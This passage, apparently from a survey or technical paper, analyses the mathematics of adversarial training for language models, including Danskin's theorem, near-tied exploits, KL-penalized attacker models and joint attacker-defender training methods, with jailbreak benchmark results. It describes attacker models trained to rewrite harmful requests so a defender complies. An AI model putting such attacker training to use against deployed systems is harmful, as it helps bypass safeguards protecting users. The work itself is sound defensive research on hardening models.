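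Differentiability usually holds as well. The parameters $\theta$ affect the loss only through the probabilities of the defender's responses. The judge's score for a fixed response does not depend on $\theta$, so the judge can be a black box that outputs only yes or no. The response probabilities must be smooth in $\theta$, which is true of most language models that sample from their full distribution. Under greedy decoding, a tiny change in $\theta$ can switch the most likely token and alter the whole response, making the loss jump. In models that send each token to a few specialized subnetworks, a change in which subnetworks are selected can also cause a jump.

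Two prompts seldom have exactly equal losses, so the maximizer is usually unique and the theorem provides a gradient. But near-ties can make that gradient useless for steps of practical size. Suppose A's loss in the example starts at 1.01 instead of 1. Exploit A is now the only maximizer, so the gradient of its loss is the gradient of the worst-case loss. A step of size $\eta$ on A lowers its loss to $1.01-5\eta$ and raises B's to $1+\eta$. The worst-case loss falls only if $\eta$ is below 0.01, and the best step, about 0.0017, lowers it by less than 0.01. The earlier step of 0.1 still raises it to 1.1.

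Adversarial training tends to create such near-ties. Each successful step lowers the highest loss towards the next highest, so after many steps several exploits may be close to the maximum. Image classifiers provide some evidence that near-ties are common. Cevher shows, as Mądry and colleagues also found, that perturbations optimized from different starting points stay well apart although their losses cluster around one high value. These measurements don't cover the gradients with respect to $\theta$, which determine whether a step does harm. Ties are dangerous when the exploits require conflicting changes to the defender, but two tied paraphrases of a prompt might need nearly the same update, in which case training on either would help with both.

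A batch with many seed requests can reduce the problem. The derivative of the average worst-case loss is the average of the per-request derivatives, so harm on one request may be outweighed by progress on others. If A and B tied on every request and the attacker used A for half of them and B for the other half, the average gradient would be $(0.5,1)$. A step of 0.1 against it would lower A's loss to 0.8 and B's to 0.95. But if the attacker used A for every request, averaging would make no difference.

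The other weak point is that the theorem as stated covers only exact maximizers, and no search can check all of the roughly $10^{90}$ prompts. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version that uses approximate maximizers.

### The theorem for distributions

An attacker model produces a distribution over prompts rather than a single prompt, so a version of the theorem for distributions is closer to actual practice. Dong and colleagues proved one for the image classifiers that they trained against distributions of perturbations. Let $J(q,\theta)$ be their inner objective for one image $z$ with label $c$, the expected loss under $q$ plus the weighted entropy, and let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the family from which the adversary chooses $q$. They could not apply the original theorem directly because a family of distributions may not be compact. For example, a sequence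 of ever-narrower bell curves closes in on a single point, and the limit has no density. Dong and colleagues instead assumed that the densities in the family are bounded and equicontinuous, which means that one common limit applies to how abruptly any of them can change. They showed that their Gaussian family meets this condition. If $J$ is also continuously differentiable in $\theta$, the maximum $\rho(\theta)=\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}J(q,\theta)$ satisfies

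$$\rho'(\theta;h)=\sup_{q\in\mathcal{Q}^\star(\theta)}h^\top\nabla_\theta J(q,\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{Q}^\star(\theta)$ is the set of maximizing distributions. If only one distribution $q^\star$ maximizes $J$, then $\nabla\rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim q^\star}[\nabla_\theta L(\theta;z+\delta,c)]$, because the entropy does not depend on $\theta$. A developer can therefore sample perturbations from $q^\star$ and average their gradients. If several distributions tie, choosing one of them carries the same risk as choosing one of several tied perturbations.

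For prompts, the additional assumption is unnecessary. A distribution over finitely many prompts is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and the set of all such lists is compact. Without an entropy term or penalty, however, any mixture of prompts that tie for the highest loss is also a maximizer. At the origin of the two-exploit example, an attacker that writes A with probability $a$ and B otherwise has an expected loss of 1 for every $a$. The defender's average gradient is $(3a-1,1)$, and a small step against it lowers both losses only when $a$ is between 1/6 and 2/3. Attackers that write A 90% of the time and a third of the time therefore get the same reward, but training on the first raises the defender's worst-case loss, while training on the second lowers it.

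The usual KL penalty removes the tie. When the attacker may choose any distribution over the allowed prompts, the tilted distribution $\pi^\star_\beta$ is the only one that maximizes the penalized score. The highest score is

$$V_\beta(\theta)=\beta\log\sum_p\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p)\,e^{\ell(\theta;p)/\beta},\qquad \nabla V_\beta(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi^\star_\beta}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;p)\big].$$

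A defender that trains on the prompts of a perfectly trained attacker thus follows the exact gradient of $V_\beta$. But $V_\beta$ is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss $\Phi$, and it gives little weight to exploits that the reference model seldom writes.

Suppose A and B are the only prompts, the reference model writes A 100 times as often as B, and $\beta=0.1$. At the origin, the ideal attacker also writes A 100 times as often as B, so the defender's average gradient is about $(1.97,1)$. A gradient descent step with step size 0.1 lowers $V_\beta$ from 1 to 0.66 but raises the worst-case loss from 1 to 1.10. If the attacker then trained to its new optimum, it would write B 79% of the time, and the defender's next updates would start to lower B's loss. But an attacker that had almost stopped writing B during training might never sample it again, and the defender would keep training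 on A.

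## When gradients at an attacker's outputs lower worst-case loss

Whether training on an attacker's prompts lowers the worst-case loss depends on how the direction of the defender's parameter updates relates to the gradients at the true maximizers. The attacker's success rate is little help in predicting this. An attacker can come within 0.01 of the worst case and still make every training step harmful. There are guarantees for attackers that stay close to the maximum throughout training, and weaker ones for attackers that do as well as their limitations allow.

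### A test for one training step

Let $g$ be the gradient the defender trains on, usually an average over the attacker's prompts. By Danskin's theorem, a small enough step along $-g$ lowers the worst-case loss for a seed request if

$$g^\top\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;p)>0\quad\text{for every } p\in P^\star(\theta).$$

If the inner product is negative at even one maximizer, the step raises the worst-case loss for that request, although progress on other requests may outweigh the increase. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient before applying it, so the rescaled gradient must have a positive inner product at every maximizer.

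In the two-exploit example, both losses start at 1, and an attacker that writes A with probability $w$ and B otherwise produces the average gradient $(3w-1,\,1)$. A small descent step along this gradient lowers the worst-case loss only if the gradient's inner products with A's gradient, $6w-1$, and with B's, $2-3w$, are both positive, which requires $w$ between 1/6 and 2/3. If the attacker writes A 90% of the time, a step of size 0.1 lowers A's loss to 0.56 but raises B's loss, and therefore the worst-case loss, to 1.07.

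The acceptable range depends on how strongly the exploits conflict. If two tied exploits have gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ whose inner product is $-c$, with $c>0$, the mixture passes when

$$\frac{c}{\|g_A\|^2+c}\;<\;w\;<\;\frac{\|g_B\|^2}{\|g_B\|^2+c}.$$

If the gradients had the same lengths but an inner product of −3 instead of −1, $w$ would have to be between 0.375 and 0.4. Even an attacker that split its prompts equally between the two exploits would then fail, so covering both exploits is not always enough. If the inner product is positive, every mixture passes, and narrowing to one exploit doesn't harm the direction of a small step.

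For steps of practical size, prompts just below the maximum also matter, because one of them can become the new worst case. If no prompt's gradient is longer than $M$, a step of size $\eta$ changes each loss by at most $\eta M\|g\|$, so only prompts within $2\eta M\|g\|$ of the maximum can overtake it. In the example, $M$ is about 2.24. A step of 0.001 on A's gradient requires checking prompts within 0.01 of the maximum, and a step of 0.1 requires checking those within 1.

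A developer can run part of this test by using a separate search to find some strong prompts, then comparing the gradient at each with the planned update. A negative inner product predicts that the update will make that prompt more harmful. The gradients are noisy because they depend on sampled responses, and the check covers only exploits that the search finds.

### Nearly the worst prompt, but the wrong direction

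If B's starting loss is instead 0.99 and everything else stays the same, A is the only maximizer, and an attacker that writes only B is within 0.01 of the maximum. A step of 0.1 on B's gradient lowers B's loss to 0.79 but raises A's loss, and therefore the worst-case loss, from 1 to 1.1.

As with exact ties, a lower learning rate only makes the damage smaller. A better attack score doesn't help either. If B started at 0.9999, the attacker would be within 0.0001 of the maximum, but the inner product of the two gradients would still be −1.

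The attacker's gradient needs to be close to the gradient at the maximizer. Let $g^\star$ be the gradient at a unique maximizer. Then

$$g^\top g^\star\ \ge\ \|g^\star\|\,\big(\|g^\star\|-\|g-g^\star\|\big),$$

so the step passes the test whenever the error $\|g-g^\star\|$ is smaller than $\|g^\star\|$. In this example the error is 3 and the length of $g^\star$ is 2.24. To guarantee progress from a small gap in loss, a theorem for single steps has to link that gap to the error in the gradient.

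### How concavity would help, and whether images have it

Wang and colleagues prove such a link for image classifiers. Let $f(\theta,u)$ be the loss on an altered image $u$, and $U$ the set of allowed versions of one training image. They make three assumptions:

- **Smoothness.** The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ changes by at most $L_{\theta\theta}$ times any change in the parameters and at most $L_{\theta u}$ times any change in the image. The gradient $\nabla_u f$ changes by at most $L_{u\theta}$ times any change in the parameters.
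- **Strong concavity.** For some $\mu>0$ and every pair of images in $U$, $f(\theta,u_1)\le f(\theta,u_2)+\nabla_u f(\theta,u_2)^\top(u_1-u_2)-\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|u_1-u_2\|^2$.
- **Bounded noise.** The gradient from a random batch has a variance of at most $\sigma^2$.

They measure the quality of an attack result $\hat u$ by how much further the loss could rise if it continued in a straight line at its current slope:

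$$c(\hat u)=\max_{u\in U}\,(u-\hat u)^\top\nabla_u f(\theta,\hat u).$$

If this is at most $\tau$, strong concavity puts $\hat u$ within $\sqrt{\tau/\mu}$ of the true maximizer. Smoothness then limits the error in the training gradient to

$$\|\hat g-g\|\le L_{\theta u}\sqrt{\tau/\mu}.$$

For example, with $L_{\theta u}=10$, $\mu=1$ and $\tau=0.01$, the error is at most 1.

The full theorem covers $T$ training steps. Let $\Delta$ be the initial worst-case loss minus the lowest achievable one, and let $L=L_{\theta u}L_{u\theta}/\mu+L_{\theta\theta}$. With a suitable step size and large enough $T$,

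$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\Phi(\theta_t)\|^2\ \le\ 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta u}^2\,\tau}{\mu}.$$

Longer training shrinks the first term, while the second remains as long as the attack stops at $\tau$.

If the loss were strongly concave over the whole allowed set, it would have a single peak, but for real classifiers it has more than one. Wang and colleagues describe the inner problem as typically non-concave. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss dips in the middle of the line between two peaks, which a concave function cannot do. A smaller perturbation limit makes the problem more nearly concave but less interesting for security.

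Without concavity, $c(\hat u)=0$ no longer means the attack has found the maximum. Liang and colleagues give an example with the loss $\max(\theta u,0)^2$, where $u$ lies between −1 and 1. At $\theta=1$, the worst case is $u=1$, with a loss of 1 and a gradient of 2. If the search stops at $u=0$, the slope of the loss is zero, so $c(\hat u)=0$, which would indicate perfect convergence. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ is also zero there, so training does not update the classifier.

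The measure is still informative in practice. When Wang and colleagues trained small CIFAR-10 classifiers against attacks with different step sizes, the most robust ones had trained on images whose values of $c$ were concentrated near zero. The training images had almost the same losses in every run, so loss alone would not have identified the better attack. Wang and colleagues then trained a larger network on attacks whose convergence improved over time. Its accuracy under a 20-step attack was 48.7%, compared with 45.8% for the network from Mądry and colleagues. Part of that gain could come from easier examples early in training rather than better gradients.

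For prompts, the concavity assumption has no direct counterpart, since no straight line connects one prompt to another.

### Attackers that stay close throughout training

A different guarantee does without concavity, but it covers a whole training run rather than a single step. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) studies training in which, at every step, the attack comes within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum for the current parameters. The central argument needs smoothness only in $\theta$, so it also works for prompts. If $p_t$ is the attack at step $t$ and $H$ limits how fast the gradients change, then for any other parameters $\theta'$,

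$$\Phi(\theta')\ \ge\ \ell(\theta';p_t)\ \ge\ \Phi(\theta_t)-\varepsilon+\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_t;p_t)^\top(\theta'-\theta_t)-\tfrac{H}{2}\|\theta'-\theta_t\|^2.$$

The first inequality holds because the maximum is at least the loss on any single prompt. The second uses smoothness and $p_t$ being within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. Together they mean that any parameters with a much lower worst-case loss must lie in a direction that also lowers the loss on $p_t$, unless they are far from the current parameters.

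The worst-case loss can have kinks, so the theorem measures progress on a smoothed version,

$$\tilde\Phi(\theta)=\min_{\theta'}\big\{\Phi(\theta')+H\|\theta'-\theta\|^2\big\}.$$

For parameters $\bar\theta$ picked at random from a run of $T+1$ steps with step size $\gamma/\sqrt{T+1}$, it gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\tilde\Phi(\bar\theta)\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2\big(\tilde\Phi(\theta_0)-\min\Phi+HM^2\gamma^2\big)}{\gamma\sqrt{T+1}}+4H\varepsilon,$$

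where $M$ again limits the length of each prompt's gradient. After long training, the typical gradient of the smoothed loss is at most about $2\sqrt{H\varepsilon}$. With $H=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 0.2. A gradient that small means there is a point within 0.1 of the current parameters where the worst-case loss is nearly flat, with a subgradient no longer than 0.2. The point may still be a poor local solution with a high worst-case loss.

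The guarantee is consistent with the example in which training on B does harm. After a step of size $\eta$ on B, the loss of exploit A exceeds that of B by $0.01+3\eta$. An attacker that must stay within 0.02 of the maximum therefore has to switch to A once $\eta$ exceeds about 0.0033, when the worst-case loss has risen by only 0.0033. The worst-case loss also recovers from larger steps if the attacker switches. A step of 0.1 on B raises it to 1.1, and an equal step on A then lowers it to 0.89. If the attacker keeps writing B, it violates the condition and the loss of A keeps rising.

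The same argument works for a trained attacker if its average loss replaces the loss of $p_t$. The proof sums the errors over all steps, so $\varepsilon$ can be the attacker's total gap averaged over training. An occasional large gap therefore does limited damage, but a persistent one is more serious. For example, with $H=1$ and an average gap of 0.3, the limit on the gradient is 1.1, which may be no smaller than the gradient at the start of training.

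This probably explains the success of adversarial training on images better than concavity does. Restarted attacks on image classifiers reach nearly the same loss each time, which suggests that $\varepsilon$ is small. However, the theorem's smoothness assumption does not strictly hold for networks with ReLUs. The success also has a limited scope. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when the inner solution is inexact, but that training still works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation it used.

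### The attainable value and the gap above it

A narrow attacker may never come close to the true maximum. What it can offer is the best result possible for an attacker of its kind. Let $\bar\ell(\theta,\phi)$ be the average loss of the prompts from an attacker with parameters $\phi$. The attainable value is

$$V(\theta)=\max_\phi\,\bar\ell(\theta,\phi).$$

If $\phi^\star$ attains this maximum and both functions are differentiable, then

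$$\nabla V(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\bar\ell(\theta,\phi^\star).$$

The proof uses the fact that $V(\theta') \ge \bar\ell(\theta',\phi^\star)$ for any parameters $\theta'$, with equality at $\theta'=\theta$. The difference between the two sides is therefore smallest at $\theta$, so its gradient there is zero. Where $V$ has a kink, tied attackers cause the same problem as tied prompts.

Munk, Harvey and Wood (2020), in *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training*, prove this result for generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains one network to produce realistic data and another, the adversary, to tell that data from real examples. They point out that the adversary is essentially never optimal in practice, and that nobody can calculate the resulting error in the first network's gradient. They add a penalty on the squared length of the adversary's gradient, which encourages the first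 network to move to places where the adversary has little left to learn. The penalty improved image quality on all three datasets they tried.

The same penalty could backfire for a language model. If the defender refuses everything a narrow attacker writes, every prompt scores zero and the attacker's gradient is zero, although other exploits may still work. A zero gradient is usually necessary for an attacker to be optimal, but not sufficient.

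The result for $V$ also assumes that the defender minimizes exactly what the attacker maximizes. Paulus and colleagues instead use a non-cooperative game in which attacker and defender have separate rewards, each with a KL penalty towards its own reference model. The defender's update is then generally not a descent step on the attacker's attainable value.

Even with an optimal attacker and opposite objectives, $V$ is only part of the worst-case loss:

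$$\Phi(\theta)=V(\theta)+\Gamma(\theta),\qquad \Gamma(\theta)\ge 0.$$

The remainder $\Gamma$ is the average family gap plus the average amortization gap. A training step lowers $\Phi$ only if $V$ falls by more than $\Gamma$ grows. Suppose the attacker in the tied two-exploit example can write only A. Two steps of 0.1 lower $V$ from 1 to 0, but the worst-case loss rises from 1 to 1.2, even though the attacker is optimal within its family at every step and the defender follows the exact gradient of $V$.

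CIFAR-10 results from Mądry and colleagues show a similar gap in a real network. The single-step attack, FGSM, serves as the limited attacker, and a 7-step PGD attack is the stronger comparison. The figures are the percentage accuracy of the same wide network after three kinds of training.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | 7-step PGD | Difference between attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 28.6 |
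| On FGSM images | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 95.1 |
| On PGD images | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 6.1 |

Training on FGSM images made the network almost immune to FGSM but removed the little resistance it had to PGD. The network even classified FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones (95.1% compared with 90.3%), so FGSM was clearly no longer approximating the worst case.

A gap can also grow because the attacker's search stops working, as it did against the overconfident text classifiers that Raina and colleagues tested. A defender that refuses nearly every prompt may give a reinforcement-learning attacker just as little signal.

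Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that gradient search finds only local maxima, and proposed considering a smaller set $S'$ of allowed perturbations in which the local maximum is also the global maximum. Danskin's theorem then implies that training makes progress against an adversary restricted to $S'$. This is the attainable-value result with a restricted set in place of a restricted attacker. A suitable $S'$ always exists, because it can contain just the one perturbation that the search found. In that case, the argument shows only that training on an adversarial example lowers the loss on that example. Progress on the full set also requires lower loss on the other perturbations.

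### The soft maximum under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the ideal attacker's score for one request is $V_\beta(\theta)=\beta\log\sum_p\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p)\,e^{\ell(\theta;p)/\beta}$. This is a soft maximum, a smooth function that approaches the true maximum as $\beta$ falls. If $p^\star$ is a maximizer, keeping only its term in the sum gives the left-hand side of

$$\Phi(\theta)-\beta\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p^\star)}\ \le\ V_\beta(\theta)\ \le\ \Phi(\theta).$$

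The right-hand inequality holds because no prompt has a loss above $\Phi(\theta)$. With $\beta=0.005$, the weight Tava used, and a maximizer whose log-probability under the reference model is −60, the soft maximum is within $0.005\times60=0.3$ of the worst-case loss. With $\beta=0.1$, the bound on this gap is 6, which is too loose to be informative for losses between 0 and 1.

The bound can be nearly exact. If the maximizer has a loss of 0.9 and every other prompt has a loss of 0.2, then $V_\beta$ is 0.6 at the smaller weight. A rare exploit with a smaller advantage can have almost no effect on $V_\beta$. Suppose training has lowered the loss of all common prompts to 0.05, while one prompt with log-probability −60 still has a loss of 0.30. The ideal attacker would write that prompt about once in 22,000 attempts, and $V_\beta$ would be almost exactly 0.05.

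The bound is less pessimistic when many prompts use the same exploit. If exploit $E$ consists of prompts within $\tau$ of the maximum,

$$V_\beta(\theta)\ \ge\ \Phi(\theta)-\tau-\beta\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(E)}.$$

If the reference model writes an exploit once in a million attempts, and all of the exploit's prompts are within 0.02 of the maximum, the shortfall is at most 0.09 at $\beta=0.005$. The dangerous exploits are still the rare ones that work in only a few phrasings.

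The penalty also supplies the concavity that prompts lack, in the attacker's probabilities instead of its text. An attacker that writes prompts from a distribution $q$ has a penalized score of $V_\beta-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^\star_\beta)$, where $\pi^\star_\beta$ is the ideal tilted distribution. If its score is $\varepsilon$ below the best, the KL divergence is $\varepsilon/\beta$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits the sum of the absolute differences in probability to $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\beta}$. If no prompt's gradient is longer than $M$,

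$$\big\|\mathbb{E}_{p\sim q}[\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;p)]-\nabla V_\beta(\theta)\big\|\ \le\ M\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\beta}.$$

This bound has the same form as Wang and colleagues' bound for images, with $\beta$ in place of $\mu$. If the score is 0.01 below the best, the error is at most $0.45M$ when $\beta=0.1$. When $\beta=0.005$, the bound is $2M$, which is useless because it holds for any two distributions. A strong penalty therefore makes the gradient reliable, but the objective may be far from the worst case. Weakening the penalty brings the objective closer but makes its gradient much more sensitive to imperfect training.

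A soft maximum can also help after the attacker has written its prompts. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) applies one to the losses $L_1,\dots,L_B$ of a batch of adversarial examples:

$$\lambda\rho+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ and $\kappa$ are positive constants, and one version of the method chooses the $\lambda\ge0$ that minimizes the expression. The defender's gradient weights each example in proportion to $e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}$, so examples with higher loss count more. With $\lambda+\kappa=0.05$ and 64 examples, the logarithmic term is within $0.05\log 64\approx0.21$ of the highest loss in the batch. This bound doesn't depend on how unlikely the examples are under a reference model, but the maximum is only over the batch.

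Weighting by loss could compensate for a narrow attacker that still writes some varied prompts. For the attacker that writes A 90% of the time, the first step raises B's loss to 1.07 and lowers A's to 0.56. B makes up a tenth of the next batch, but with $\lambda+\kappa=0.1$ it gets 95% of the weight, and a second step of 0.1 lowers the worst-case loss to 0.89. With equal weights, the second step would raise it to 1.14. If B were missing from the batch, the weights would make no difference.

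### What a lasting gap leaves behind

The bounds for images, near-optimal attacks and penalized attackers all contain a square root, like the one that Rohleff and Schropp derive for variational autoencoders. If the encoder's output stays within a distance $d$ of the best nearby output in the long run, the size of the outer objective's gradient keeps returning to at most $Cd$, for a constant $C$. A lasting gap of $G$ allows a distance of order $\sqrt{G}$, and so an error of the same order.

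If $d is small enough and training keeps returning close to a well-behaved optimum, it eventually stays within $2Cd/m$ of that optimum, where $m$ is the curvature of the outer objective there. Removing the error completely would require more and more encoder updates between outer steps. Rohleff and Schropp note that implementations usually fix the number of updates, so the result with a lasting error applies in practice. Attacker developers also commonly fix the number of updates per round.

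The remaining error concerns the best objective that the encoder's family of distributions allows, so the family gap is not part of it. At the points where training settles without a lasting encoder error, the gradient of the true likelihood equals the gradient of the family gap. Adversarial training has an exact parallel. Where $V$ is flat and the functions are differentiable,

$$\nabla\Phi(\theta)=\nabla\Gamma(\theta).$$

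The defender may then be able to lower its worst-case loss further, but an optimal limited attacker provides no gradient in that direction.

Rohleff and Schropp remove the family gap's effect by using the encoder only to propose solutions. They draw $K$ proposals for each data point and weight each by its likelihood under the true model relative to the proposal distribution. In the long run, the gradient of the true objective keeps returning to a level of at most $C'/K$, where $C'$ is another constant. This result requires no assumption about how well the encoder has trained. The proposals come from a heavy-tailed distribution, which keeps the weights from becoming enormous.

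A developer could treat an attacker in the same way, by giving each sampled prompt a weight proportional to

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p)\,e^{\ell(\theta;p)/\beta}}{\pi_\phi(p)}.$$

With enough samples, the weighted average gradient approaches the gradient of $V_\beta$ even if the attacker is far from optimal, provided the attacker can produce every prompt. But the number of samples needed can be very large. Suppose an exploit makes up half of the ideal distribution, but the attacker writes it once in a million attempts. Its prompts would need weights averaging 500,000, and only about 0.1% of 1,000-sample batches would include one. In the other batches, the weighted gradient would contain no information about that exploit.

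## Training attacker and defender together

Joint training updates an attacker and a defender against each other's current version, either in turn or at the same time. The defender keeps getting new attacks as old ones stop working, and there is no need to run a new search for every request. But the gradient arguments for adversarial training assume that the attacker is close to its best against the current defender, that it maximizes the same loss the defender minimizes, and that it stays fixed while the defender takes a step. Joint training can violate all three assumptions.

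### Five training methods

Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, uses one language model for both roles, with different instructions for each. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless seed request, and the defender answers it. The defender earns reward for safe answers, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the negative of that reward, plus terms for correct formatting and for keeping the seed's intent. If $R$ is a player's total reward and $o_i$ the $i$-th token of its output, the update assigns token $t$ the value

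$$A_t=R-\beta\sum_{i\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid o_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_i\mid o_{<i})}.$$

The method standardizes these values separately for each role, then makes tokens with positive values more likely and the rest less likely. The researchers found this separation critical because one model has to learn from opposite rewards.

Paulus and colleagues use two separate models in AdvGame and update both at every step. The attacker writes two prompts for each seed request, the defender answers each prompt twice, and a judge picks the better of two outputs instead of scoring each one. Both models train with the preference loss that Limbach and colleagues used for their attacker. On harmful requests, the judge prefers answers that engage with the user but redirect to safe information, and it rates plain refusals low.

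*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also trains separate models. It trains the defender for 15 steps of GRPO, then the attacker for 15, and repeats. The attacker first learns to imitate 20 kinds of rewriting, because an ordinary chat model often refuses to write attacks. AdvGRPO, from Bullwinkel and colleagues, switches between the two models every 10 steps and starts with an attacker already trained against GPT-4.1. It combines several rewards, such as one for harmful answers and one for prompts that stay faithful to the request. It standardizes each reward within its group before adding them, so that a reward with little variation still has an effect.

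La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS). ABS keeps Self-RedTeam's objective but freezes the shared model and gives the attacker and defender separate LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to the frozen ones.

All five methods have results for a Qwen2.5-7B defender. The table shows the percentage of attacks from three fixed sets of prompts that succeeded before and after training, and the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak prompts that the defender answered. The Self-RedTeam figures come from Paulus and colleagues' tests.

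| Method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 31.6 → 16.8 | 69.6 → 41.1 | 36.3 → 36.3 | 100 → 98.4 |
| AdvGame | 31.6 → 4.7 | 69.6 → 8.5 | 36.3 → 10.3 | 100 → 94.4 |
| MAGIC | 36.3 → 5.5 | 70.1 → 19.8 | 32.7 → 4.3 | 99.2 → 96.8 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 18.8 → 4.7 | 85.9 → 21.2 | 39.3 → 24.0 | 99.2 → 88.8 |
| ABS | 23.4 → 15.6 | 89.7 → 75.6 | 61.3 → 38.3 | 99.2 → 98.8 |

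The untrained model's score on WildJailbreak ranges from 69.6% to 89.7% because the groups used different judges and settings, so comparisons between rows are unreliable. Within the same evaluation, AdvGame and MAGIC each clearly beat Self-RedTeam, while ABS roughly matched it at this size. The test prompts also existed before training, so the results provide little evidence about attacks designed for the new defenders.

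### An attacker that falls behind

While the defender trains against a frozen attacker, the attacker's prompts move further from the worst case. Suppose no prompt's gradient is longer than $M$ and each defender step changes the parameters by at most $s$. In $k$ steps, the worst-case loss can rise by at most $kMs$ and the attacker's average loss can fall by at most $kMs$, so the gap between them satisfies

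$$G_{\text{after}}\le G_{\text{before}}+2kMs.$$

With $M=2$ and $s=0.005$, the gap can grow by 0.02 in one step and by 0.3 in 15 steps. A temporary lag has a limited effect, because the guarantee for nearly optimal attackers depends on the average gap over the whole run.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models start untrained, the defender dominates, because blocking weak attacks is easier than finding strong ones. Over three runs, starting with an untrained attacker raised the average success rate on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1%, but the results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 5.4 and 16.9 points respectively.

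Switching more often did not help. With a switch after every step instead of every 10 steps, attack success on WildJailbreak was 22.9%, and on DAN it rose from 22.9% to 28.2%, about one standard deviation. Frequent switching shortens the time the attacker stays frozen, but the attacker still gets only one update for each defender update. If it learns more slowly than the defender, it needs more than one.

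AdvGame tries to account for the lag. When the judge compares two attack prompts, it uses only the better of the defender's two answers to each, so the attacker trains against a slightly improved defender. Paulus and colleagues report that the defender trained this way was slightly better.

In experiments with AdvGame, the newest attacks were not always the best training data. AdvGame generates prompts and answers with a moving average of each model's recent parameters. Using the latest parameters instead raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 49.5%. But in a version of AdvGame that used GRPO, the latest parameters worked better, with attack success of 22.3% compared with 55.6% for the moving average. The averaging affects the defender's answers as well as the attacks, so these results do not isolate the effect of using older attacks. They suggest that stable training can matter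 more than having the most recent attacker.

A developer can look for lag by testing attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other, as Wen and colleagues did with 320 requests. Their attacker improved early on, then had increasing difficulty finding better attacks as the defender adapted. The researchers interpret the eventual stability as an equilibrium, but an attacker that had stopped learning would produce the same pattern. Training a new attacker against the final defender, or running an independent search for attacks, could distinguish between these explanations.

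### Alternating best responses

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) show in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that joint training may never converge, even if the attack is optimal in every round. They study a linear classifier with many features, each of which the attacker can shift by up to $\epsilon$. In their version of adversarial training, the attacker finds the worst shift for the current classifier, and the classifier then trains to the optimum against that shift.

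A feature is non-robust if its average value for each class is within $\epsilon$ of zero. The attacker can then reverse what the feature indicates. Balcan and colleagues prove that if the classifier gives such a feature a positive weight, the next weight will be zero or negative, and that a negative weight will be followed by one that is zero or positive. With enough non-robust features and strong enough regularization, the weights never converge.

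One feature is enough to show the cycle. Let the label $c$ be −1 or 1, let the feature equal $0.1c$, and let the attacker shift it by up to 0.3. The classifier has a single weight $w$ and minimizes the hinge loss plus a small penalty:

$$\max(0,\,1-c\,w z)+0.05\,w^2,$$

where $z$ is the shifted feature. If $w$ is positive, the attacker shifts the feature to $-0.2c$, and the best reply is $w=-2$. The attacker then shifts it to $0.4c$, and the best reply is $w=2.5$, after which the cycle repeats. The classifier's hinge loss on the attack it has just trained against is 0.6 or 0, but its worst-case hinge loss is 1.8 or 1.5. Ignoring the feature altogether, with $w=0$, would give a worst-case loss of 1.

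Balcan and colleagues also prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. They prove that at any equilibrium the classifier gives non-robust features no weight. For linear classifiers, a formula gives the worst shift, so a developer can substitute it into the loss and minimize the result directly. Balcan and colleagues show that this produces a robust classifier.

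The failure depends on the defender training to its optimum against a frozen attack. If the attacker responds after every small step, the weight in the example moves towards zero and stays within about one step of it. Language-model defenders take 10 or 15 small steps between attacker updates, which usually leaves them far from their optimum. Training on a mixture of old and new attacks also helps. With equal shares of the two shifts, the best weight is 1 and the worst-case loss is 1.2. These points weaken the objection but do not prove that joint training of language models converges, because the losses are not convex and the attackers are imperfect.

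### Rewards that do not mirror each other

In a zero-sum game, the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy. Gibberish is neither a helpful answer to a harmless request nor a good way to deflect a harmful one, so an attacker could win just by confusing the defender into producing it. In AdvGame, the attacker instead tries to make the defender comply with harmful requests and deflect harmless ones, so it has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

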